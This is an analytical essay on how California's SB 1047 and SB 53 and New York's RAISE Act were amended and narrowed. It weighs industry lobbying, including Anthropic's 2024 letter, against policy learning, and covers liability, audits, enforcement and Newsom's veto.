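# How industry pressure reshaped AI safety bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

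## How state bills get changed, and two explanations for narrowing

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California and New York debated three bills about the risk that the most powerful AI models could cause, or help someone cause, a catastrophe. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm before releasing a model and held them liable in court if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after its sponsor agreed to replace much of its text with text from SB 53.

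All three bills became narrower over time, covering fewer companies, requiring less of them, or giving the state weaker enforcement powers. Observers disagree about whether AI companies caused these changes or lawmakers came to think that lighter rules would work better.

### What each kind of duty requires

The bills concern frontier models, general-purpose AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a bulletin from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that the California law and the final New York law both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Both count 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, as a catastrophe.

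Suppose a company has finished training such a model, and its own tests suggest the model would give a novice useful help in making a dangerous virus. The kind of duty in the law determines what the company must do next.

- Under a release duty, the company may not release the model until it has dealt with the danger, for instance by adding safeguards and testing them. If the remaining risk is unreasonable, it has to hold the model back.
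- Under a transparency duty, the company publishes a safety plan, its own written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and reports what it does about the virus problem. The law does not say how much risk is too much, so the company may still release the model. Reporting a serious incident to the state is also a transparency duty.
- Liability concerns the harm itself. If someone makes the virus with the model's help and people die, the company may have to pay for the damage. A fine for failing to publish a plan is a different thing.
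- A third-party audit brings in an outside body to check whether the company has obeyed the law or its own safety plan.

These duties depend on one another. If lawmakers remove the audit requirement, the wording of the safety plan requirement stays the same, but no outside body has to check whether the company follows its plan. The duties also depend on pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to sue or fine a developer before anyone is harmed. Without it, a release duty has little force until after the harm it is meant to prevent.

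### Where the text can change

A California bill can change at almost any point before its final vote. Capitol Weekly's *Types of bill amendments in the California Legislature* lists author's amendments, committee amendments and floor amendments. According to the California State Assembly's glossary, the legislator who wrote the bill can submit changes before a committee hearing, and the house can adopt them without a hearing if the committee's chair signs them. Committee amendments come from the committee considering the bill, and floor amendments come once the bill is before the full house.

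Bills that cost the state money also go through an appropriations committee in each house, the stage the public sees least. Under the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules*, a bill with a fiscal effect of $150,000 or more generally goes onto the "suspense file", a list of bills that the committee sets aside and decides on together later. (The Senate's threshold is $50,000.) Witnesses can speak at the bill's first hearing, but only about its cost, and the committee takes no testimony when it votes on the suspense file. CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that covers California's government, reported that lawmakers make these decisions "ahead of time, in secret" and then announce them quickly. In the summer of 2024 the two committees stopped about a third of the 830 bills on their lists. CalMatters (2025) wrote that for most such bills, only lobbyists, lawmakers, a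 few staff and the governor's policy team know exactly why.

Lorena Gonzalez, a former Assembly member who once chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, told CalMatters that it was unfair to call the process secretive, since anyone can read and comment on the cost estimates and staff analyses. She is right about the costs, but the reasons for an amendment are harder to find. The committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025), dated 29 August, give most bills a line or two. SB 53's entry records that the bill passed "as amended" to strike the third-party audit and raise the threshold for a covered developer from $100 million to $500 million, but gives no reason for either change. Many entries attribute the changes to the bill's author and a few to the committee, but SB 53's entry, like many others, does not attribute them to anyone.

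The same list includes cuts to dozens of bills that have nothing to do with frontier models. One on automated decision systems lost its appeal process, and one on conspiracies against trade lost its longer jail terms. Cuts on the suspense file are routine in Sacramento, so the cut to SB 53 is not by itself evidence of pressure from the AI industry.

The text of late floor amendments is more visible. California voters approved Proposition 54 in 2016, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 54, Public Display of Legislative Bills Prior to Vote (2016)*. The measure requires a bill and any changes to it to be online for at least 72 hours before the legislature can pass it, except in an emergency (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2016). Anyone can therefore compare the last two versions of a bill before the vote, but the talks behind the new wording remain private. A spokesman for SB 53's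 author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes to that bill had come out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made the individual edits, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions".

In New York, a bill can still be changed after the legislature passes it. The governor can negotiate changes with the sponsor and the legislative leaders and sign the original bill in return for their agreement. The leaders then introduce a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that writes the changes into the law. MultiState notes that these changes can be technical or can weaken the law substantially. The second bill is public and the legislature votes on it, but by then the private bargaining is over. Lawmakers passed the RAISE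 Act in June 2025 and Hochul had until the end of the year to act, which left plenty of time for lobbying. California's governor can only sign or veto a bill as passed, so his staff have to bargain before the final vote.

### Industry influence and policy learning

The first explanation is industry influence, meaning that the companies that would have had to carry out the duties persuaded lawmakers and governors to remove them. If so, the changes should match what companies and their trade groups had asked for. They should also tend to come late, when the bill's supporters have little time to react, and without a public reason.

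The second explanation is policy learning, in which lawmakers changed the bills because evidence or expert advice showed that another design would work better. If so, the changes should match the advice. They should also add some duties while removing others, because there is no reason to expect evidence always to favour the lighter rule.

Learning is a serious explanation for narrowing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that backed SB 53, described transparency requirements to the San Francisco Public Press as "evidence-generating policy". Because nobody yet knows well which harms AI will cause, a state can begin by making companies disclose what they see, then use the disclosures to decide which stricter rules are worth having. Someone who eventually wants strong regulation could accept that sequence. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes much further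 and argues that legislatures should rarely write technology-specific law, because they have to commit to answers before the questions have settled. By that argument, a narrower statute may be better regardless of who asked for it.

Influence need not be improper. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A company that explains to a senator why a clause would not work in practice may influence the bill, but that is not capture if the public is better off for it. The public interest is also hard to define. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, they collected 14 different goals, so honest observers can agree on who caused a change and still disagree on whether it was capture.

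The two explanations are easiest to tell apart where experts and companies wanted different things. The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 supported third-party audits, but neither state's final law requires them. This counts against learning as the reason lawmakers cut the audit requirement, unless they had other evidence they did not publish, but it does not show who asked for the cut.

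### Why the details are worth fighting over

A company that dislikes a bill can try to kill it or change it. A killed bill may come back, as Wiener's did the year after the veto. A change to a definition gets less attention, and once it is law it can last for years and serve as a model for other states.

Amy McKay, a political scientist at the University of Exeter, has studied such small, targeted provisions, which she calls microlegislation, in the drafting of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform. She compared written requests from 866 groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee, and used plagiarism-detection software to find passages that senators had taken from lobbyists' documents. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, a campaign contribution was associated with a rise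 from 7 to 26 percent in the predicted chance that a group got an amendment it wanted. Money was more closely linked to results at the amendment stage than in public votes and floor debate, and it mattered more where legislators had no strong preference of their own.

*Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2019) names three conditions under which contributions are more likely to win a favour: a single legislator can deliver it, only the contributing group benefits, and it attracts no negative attention. California's suspense file fits the first and third conditions rather well, because the committee's chair has great power over it and the public sees little. It fits the second less neatly, because dropping an audit duty helps every large developer, not just one. The health study also has limits, since most of the phrases McKay traced never reached the final bill, and groups may simply give money to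 senators who already agree with them.

The AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using regulation to shut out competitors, the older theory of capture and the one Dickinson stresses. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than the government does. Another pointed to efforts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so these are outsiders' judgements. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

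California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 is an earlier case of a fight over details. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the state ballot, and large technology and telecoms companies had paid for a campaign against it. Legislators offered to pass a privacy law if he withdrew the measure. They passed the law, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it, on the last day Mactaggart could withdraw the measure. The ballot measure would have let consumers sue over violations in general, while the act let them sue only over certain data breaches and left the rest to the attorney general. Companies still faced privacy regulation, but with far fewer potential lawsuits than under the ballot measure.

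### Matches, causes and baselines

A match between a company's letter and the next draft of a bill does not alone show that the company caused the change. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. It also cites studies of federal rulemaking that found, at best, weak links between what commenters requested and what the final rules contained. Agencies work under different procedures from legislatures, so the size of those links may not be the same for state bills, but inferring influence from matching text is difficult in both settings.

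A bill can change in the way a trade group asked without the group having caused the change. If the group asks for a higher revenue threshold and the next draft has one, the bill's author may have wanted to spare start-ups all along, an academic may have made the same request, or the governor's staff may have insisted on it for their own reasons. A group that asks for twenty changes will also see a few of them happen even if it has no influence. Industry can also influence a bill without making a request, because an author who expects a veto may drop a clause before any company has written a letter.

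An amendment that matches a group's request is better evidence of influence when the two share wording, because shared wording is hard to attribute to coincidence. Carlson (2025), in *Statutes and Special Interests*, compared the testimony of 2,137 witnesses with amendments to 108 bills on Native American affairs in Congress, and found similar and sometimes identical wording. Carlson's cases also show that groups with little power can win amendments this way, so influence through drafting is not limited to rich industries.

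Even when the cause is clear, the size of a change depends on the starting point, and a law looks weaker compared with its strongest draft than with no law at all. The legislature passed the RAISE Act with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final version lowered them to $1 million and $3 million. The new maximums are a tenth of what lawmakers had voted for, though the one for repeat violations is still three times California's maximum. New York's bill also originally contained an audit duty, which an amendment removed before the legislature voted, so a comparison that starts from the June 2025 text misses that cut. Starting from the first draft can overstate the change, because an author who expects to bargain may ask for more than he hopes to get.

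## SB 1047: its original duties and the amendments of 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. In between, lawmakers rewrote large parts of it. *Bill Texts* (2024), a list of versions from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, shows five amended texts between June and August alone. Newsom vetoed the final version on 29 September, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Some amendments loosened the bill and others tightened it, but most of the tightening came before August.

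### What the bill first required

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that could be expected to perform about as well. As far as anyone knew, no company had yet trained one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, includes a statement by Wiener that the largest existing models were trained with about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

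The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of similar severity.

A developer's duties began before training. It first had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model could be used to cause one of these harms, or would come close. It had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that other people might later make to the model. A developer that could make the determination certified its reasons to the state and escaped most of the other duties. The Senate committee's staff expected that most developers would be unable to make it before training.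 Those developers had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification
- make sure they could shut it down completely, including its copies
- write and follow a safety plan that set out their tests, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and the conditions for a shutdown
- follow relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and from a new state office, along with industry best practice
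- refrain from training the model at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

After training, the developer had to test the model and try again to rule out the danger. If it could not, it had to add safeguards before release, and it could not release the model if the risk was still unreasonable. Each year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false certificate could have been a crime. By March the bill also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run.

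Developers would send the certificates and incident reports to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in California's Department of Technology. The Division would also issue safety guidance, advise the attorney general on possible violations, accredit outside auditors and charge fees to cover its costs. Developers would have to use outside auditors only "as appropriate".

The bill also imposed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to check who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for. The company also had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work in an emergency. Wiener described these checks as protection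 against malicious actors and foreign adversaries.

Another section concerned competition and had little to do with catastrophes. It required operators of computing clusters and frontier developers to publish uniform prices, but allowed discounts for universities and public bodies. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models and could favour their own businesses.

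The attorney general would have enforced the bill. Under the March version, a developer could be fined for any violation, up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for the first and up to 30 percent for later ones. More drastic remedies, such as an order to delete the model, were available only after harm had occurred or when public safety was at imminent risk.

### The spring amendments and open-source models

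A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued against the bill. It said that a developer cannot test a model that does not exist, so asking for a safety determination before training put developers in a catch-22. The Senate committee's staff replied that the bill only asked developers to decide whether they could make the determination, and let them train with precautions if they could not. The coalition also objected to measuring a model's danger by computing power, arguing that a small model developed with malicious intent can do more harm than a large one developed responsibly.

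Other groups wanted a stricter bill. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, asked lawmakers to add independent audits and drop the $500 million damage threshold. The committee's staff liked the audit idea and suggested Wiener consider it.

The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". By June, a developer qualified for the exemption if it could give "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked dangerous capabilities and would not come close to having them. The text specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The earlier wording, about excluding a possibility, could have suggested a standard close to proof.

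LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records that the Senate Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 6 May. The full Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

The next set of changes mostly helped open-source developers, who publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and alter them. The February text was a particular problem for these developers because they cannot shut down every copy of a model, or control how people use it, once thousands of people have downloaded it.

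By 5 June, the shutdown duty covered only copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, and it excluded models shared under a general licence that was not individually negotiated. If someone else fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new data) with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original, the result counted as a new model rather than a derivative. To fall under the bill, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for computing power. That test replaced the February wording about similar performance and excluded cheaper models, however capable.

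The Chamber of Commerce's coalition acknowledged that these were important steps for the open-source community. It still opposed the bill.

### How the Assembly privacy committee changed the bill in June

In the Assembly, the bill went first to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) says the committee's amendments "clarify and strengthen" the bill, and it prints the old wording alongside the new. That description of the amendments is fair on most points.

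The committee abolished the limited duty exemption. Its staff quoted and agreed with the Chamber of Commerce's argument that the exemption created a catch-22, because developers confusingly had to assess a model before it existed. The Chamber wanted lighter duties, but the committee solved the problem by applying the full set to every developer of a covered model, which made the bill stricter.

The committee also made the release ban firmer. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Senate committee's staff had read this as a ban, but the Assembly's staff looked up "refrain" in a dictionary and concluded that a developer might comply just by trying not to release the model. Under the new wording, a developer "shall not" release such a model.

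As amended, the bill would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The Future of Life Institute had asked for something close to this in the spring, so the later drafts included requests from outside industry as well.

The committee rewrote three definitions with gaps that a company could have exploited. Under the first, a developer could have copied its own model onto different machines and claimed that the copy was an exempt "derivative". The definition of a developer excluded a "computing cluster", and the staff wondered whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and training on it. The third definition excluded harms that someone could easily have caused without AI, so the bill might not have covered a robot that stabbed many people, because its maker could have stabbed them without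 it.

The bill's rule on fine-tuning was harder to fix. A developer remained responsible for modified versions of its model until someone had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power used to train the smallest covered model. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The staff put this at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. The committee let the Frontier Model Division revise the thresholds from 2027 instead of trying to choose a better number itself. It also created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the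 Division.

The committee also loosened the bill, though its summary does not emphasise this. The marked-up text shows that the committee deleted the ban on training a model that poses an unreasonable risk and kept only the ban on using or releasing one. It also replaced the duty to implement all relevant guidance with a duty to consider it, and exempted modified copies outside a developer's control from the developer's shutdown duty.

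### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Until then, the organised industry response had been mostly opposition. Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, instead offered conditional support in a letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It declined to support the bill as written, but promised support if lawmakers made all the changes it listed. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

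The company accepted that developers had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks on their own. It wanted the law to require every developer of a model costing more than $100 million to publish a safety plan, but to let each developer decide what the plan contained. The state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had no plan, ignored it, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened and a poor safety plan had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal or terrorist had also played a part.

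Anthropic called this deterrence and argued for it from its own experience. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. If the people who wrote a plan had trouble interpreting it, the company argued, a state agency with no experience building such models could easily write standards that were burdensome or useless. Anthropic preferred to let companies experiment until good practice emerged.

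The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which the standards would have bound. It is weakest on companies that do not believe in the risk. Anthropic wrote that sceptics could choose not to prepare for catastrophes, "though they do so at their own peril". But a developer that wrongly dismisses the risk also endangers the public, and most of the people killed in a catastrophe would not be its shareholders. This is the main reason for rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

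### What the August amendments changed

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called significant. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor of the bill, listed the changes and the reasons for them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He attributed them to talks with industry, academic and open-source groups.

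The table below compares Anthropic's requests with the version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed. That version also includes some further changes made on 22 August.

| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the computing threshold | No Division. The Agency updates the threshold, up or down, and also issues audit rules and safety guidance | Largely granted |
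| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Developers file a "statement of compliance" with no perjury clause | Granted |
| Remove uniform pricing | The section is gone | Granted |
| Count someone who fine-tunes a model as its developer only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Largely granted |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Plan quality is the first of four factors, none of them conclusive | Granted |
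| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Fines on developers for safety violations require harm or an imminent risk. Court orders do not | Largely granted |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the Division | Developers publish a redacted plan, and the attorney general can see the full one | Largely granted |
| Allow outside testing before the required tests are complete | The pre-release duties do not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation" | Granted |
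| Lower expectations for exact, repeatable tests | Developers record test details before release, not before training, but outsiders must still be able to repeat the tests | Partly granted |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | No mention of deletion, but courts can order any appropriate relief | Partly granted |
| Leave the contents of the plan to the company | The plan must meet nine listed requirements | Refused |
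| Remove customer checks by computing clusters | The checks remain | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Refused |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the safety plan | Protection also covers other breaches and dangerous models outside the bill | Refused |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors' workers keep their protection, but can use the developer's reporting system | Mostly refused |
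| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm and exclude US military and intelligence work | The catch-all remains. Duties give way only where they strictly conflict with a federal contract | Mostly refused |
| No request | Binding rules for auditors, and fines for auditors who break them | Added |
| No request | A board of nine members instead of five | Added |

Anthropic won about half of what it asked for, including the changes that mattered most to the bill's structure. The two additions at the bottom ran against the letter, which wanted less state supervision. The larger board gained experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, while industry kept a single seat, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. (SB 53 later adopted the 15 days.)

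The June text required developers, starting in 2028, to obtain an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final text dropped that requirement, but it moved the first audits up to 2026 and made them annual.

The fine-tuning threshold was a smaller concession than it looks. Any model covered because of its original training had cost more than $100 million, so the 10 percent figure in Anthropic's formula would always have applied. Under that formula, someone could have spent almost $100 million modifying a billion-dollar model without becoming its developer. Lawmakers kept a flat $10 million, which no agency could change, and paired it with the existing computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million, as the bill's supporters estimated, then reaching that threshold cost at least $30 million, and the new dollar figure would have made no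 difference until computing became much cheaper or the Agency lowered the computing threshold.

Some of the matches in the table are also weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than they seem. The June text already required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions, with a list of factors for a jury to weigh, including whether the developer's safety plan was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. The same phrase appears in the final bill's reasonable-care factors but not in Anthropic's letter. The Assembly committee had also already moved the Division into the Government Operations Agency, so that agency was the natural body to take over its work.

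Others shared some of Anthropic's complaints. The Chamber of Commerce had objected to criminal liability in June, and Calvin wrote that start-ups as well as larger companies had criticised the pricing rules. The $10 million figure is stronger evidence of the letter's influence, since the June text had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning. The dates and the number of matches make it very likely that Anthropic influenced the August package, though other companies may have done so too.

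### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The standard developers had to meet changed throughout the bill. The June version required a safety plan to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the final text required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

Reasonable assurance concerns how confident the developer can be about the result, while reasonable care concerns what the developer does. Suppose a developer takes every precaution known to the field, but nobody can reliably measure whether its model would help a novice make a virus. The developer has arguably taken reasonable care, because a careful developer could have done no more. It may still be unable to give reasonable assurance, because the evidence does not support confidence either way.

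Calvin defended the change on the grounds that models can behave in unexpected ways and no developer can foresee every harm. He also noted that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, so judges know how to apply it. California's Civil Code already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. However, the new standard is easier to meet when the science is poor, which is also when the public has most reason to want assurance.

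The four factors in the final text were the quality of the safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison could help a company with a weak plan if other developers' plans were also weak, but it could count against a company that fell behind. Because none of the factors was conclusive, a court could still find that a whole industry's practice was careless.

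The final bill still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, no matter how much care they had taken. But the ban's wording had narrowed since June, from an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm to an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one. A developer could more easily argue that the new wording did not cover its model, particularly if the model gave an attacker only modest help.

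### What the state could do before anyone was hurt

Under the final bill, the maximum fine for a developer's first safety violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices. For later violations it was 30 percent. The earlier versions had applied the same percentages to a larger sum, all development costs except labour.

The attorney general could have sought such a fine only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. One injury would have been enough, even without a catastrophe.

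In the March and June versions, the state could fine a developer for any violation but could obtain a court order against it only in response to harm or imminent risk. The final bill reversed these conditions, so the attorney general could ask a court to make a developer comply before any harm occurred. The August amendments therefore weakened pre-harm enforcement but did not end it.

A court order works reasonably well for a continuing duty, such as having a safety plan, because a judge can tell a developer without one to write it, but it works badly for a duty with a deadline. It can't make a developer report an incident within 72 hours if the developer has already hidden it for three months, or test a model before release if the model is already out. An order can stop the company from doing it again, but without a fine the first breach costs the company little more than legal fees.

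To reassure companies, Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. That standard could make it hard for a regulator to get an injunction over a missing document, which may not seem to threaten anyone. An imminent risk would also be hard to prove, because the best evidence about a model's dangers would usually come from the developer's own tests, and a developer that had skipped them would have less evidence to hand over. The state would still receive annual statements, audit reports and incident reports, but a company that failed to send them would face no immediate fine.

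Cluster operators that failed to check their customers, and auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the rules, could have been fined before any harm occurred, up to $10 million in total for related violations. At that stage, a developer could not have been fined even for skipping the tests on a dangerous model.

The final bill protected developers from fines more than Anthropic had requested. The changes proposed in its letter would have allowed enforcement before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish or follow its safety plan, or made materially false statements about it. The letter alone therefore does not explain the broader limit in the final bill. Calvin said the change avoided "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement", but he did not name the stakeholders. Another company may have pushed for it, or Wiener may have preferred a simple rule to a list of exceptions.

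### How companies and critics responded

Wiener said the amendments dealt with the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. For months, he had given the same answer to critics who feared for small companies. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he argued before the August changes that the bill was aimed at very large and powerful models that did not yet exist.

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was substantially improved and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He added that he was not certain of this and that parts of the bill still worried him. Anthropic had promised to support the bill if it got everything it asked for, but the letter did not offer that support.

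OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Google and Meta remained opposed, as did the Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. Concessions on fines and perjury could not resolve many of their objections. The Chamber of Commerce thought the law should regulate risky uses of AI and not the technology itself, and it wanted California to wait for federal standards. The Chamber of Progress rejected the bill's purpose, and in the spring had dismissed the catastrophes described in the bill as "speculative fiction".

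Critics on the other side complained that the amendments had weakened the bill. They did weaken the fines and remove the specialist regulator, but the final text still contained a release ban, compulsory audits and rules on what safety plans had to include. It was considerably stricter than the bill Anthropic had described in July.

### Whether the amendments improved the bill

Those who said the bill had improved all had a stake in it. Calvin's organisation was trying to get it passed, and Anthropic would have had to comply with it. Their claim is more convincing for some amendments than for others.

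The changes to testing improved the bill. Anthropic had explained that a training run may last several months and that a developer cannot describe every test in full before training begins. The final bill instead called for the details before release, when the developer would know what it had built. It also clarified that outsiders could evaluate a model before the developer finished its own assessment, which a safety law should encourage. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but it influenced the bill by supplying practical knowledge that lawmakers lacked.

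The August amendments also improved public disclosure. Earlier versions had safety plans go to the Frontier Model Division, but the amended bill made developers publish redacted copies of their plans and audit reports so that researchers, journalists and competitors could compare them. Another change closed a gap in the definition of critical harm. The June version excluded harm from any information that was "publicly accessible", while the final version excluded only information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon. Under the final version, the resulting harm would count even if every paper were public.

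The case for abolishing the Division is weaker. Anthropic reasonably argued that a new office with broad powers and little experience could make bad rules. But the amendments gave the Division's main tasks to the Government Operations Agency, which also lacked that experience and had many other things to do. The larger board added some expertise, but mainly to approve rules that someone else had to write.

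Calvin explained the limit on fines by citing stakeholders' worries, but he gave no evidence that fining a company for having no safety plan would be premature. Anthropic's argument about immature science does not apply to such fines, because checking whether a company has published a plan doesn't require settled science. This is presumably why Anthropic was willing to let the state enforce the duty to publish one.

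The late rewriting also seems to have introduced a mistake. Read literally, the final definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This leaves out cheaper modifications, although the Assembly committee's staff had warned in June that a hundred examples could change a model's behaviour. Calvin's list doesn't include this exclusion, and the drafters probably inserted the new dollar figure there by accident. Developers would still have had to test for the effects of later modifications, but their duty to prevent harm from derivatives would not clearly have covered the cheaper copies.

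## The SB 1047 veto and the expert report of June 2025

Newsom's veto ended SB 1047, but it gave Wiener a year to write another bill and some idea of what the governor might sign. The experts Newsom convened after the veto made a detailed case for transparency requirements.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He said the bill lacked an empirical basis, by which he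 meant an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He was also worried about the industry, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom vetoed the bill without rejecting its aims. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. "Severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", he wrote. He did not mention liability or the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A senator who read his message literally could have introduced a new bill that covered more models and punished developers more heavily.

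If small models are dangerous, lawmakers can cover them too, so the objection about size does not by itself favour a narrower law. The objection about use fits specialised software better than a frontier model, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know what every customer will do with it. The model that sorts one customer's invoices may help another make a virus.

Both objections resemble arguments that the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made against SB 1047, though Newsom rejected the Chamber's view that California should wait for federal standards. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had also told Newsom in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

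The law Newsom signed a year later, SB 53, is a better guide to what he would accept. It kept the same computing threshold. Only developers above its revenue threshold have to publish a safety plan, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed. The law therefore still selects developers by size and not by how people use their models, and the biggest change was to the developers' duties.

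Newsom's position may still have been consistent. Casper and colleagues argue that a threshold's roughness matters much less when the duty is light, since the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. A governor could reasonably refuse to base a release ban on a crude measure of danger but accept it for a disclosure rule.

### How a veto affects the next bill

California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it rarely does, so a bill's author usually needs the governor's signature. After a veto, the author has good reason to leave out the provisions that seem to have prompted it when writing the next bill. Opponents also gain, because their warnings of another veto become more credible.

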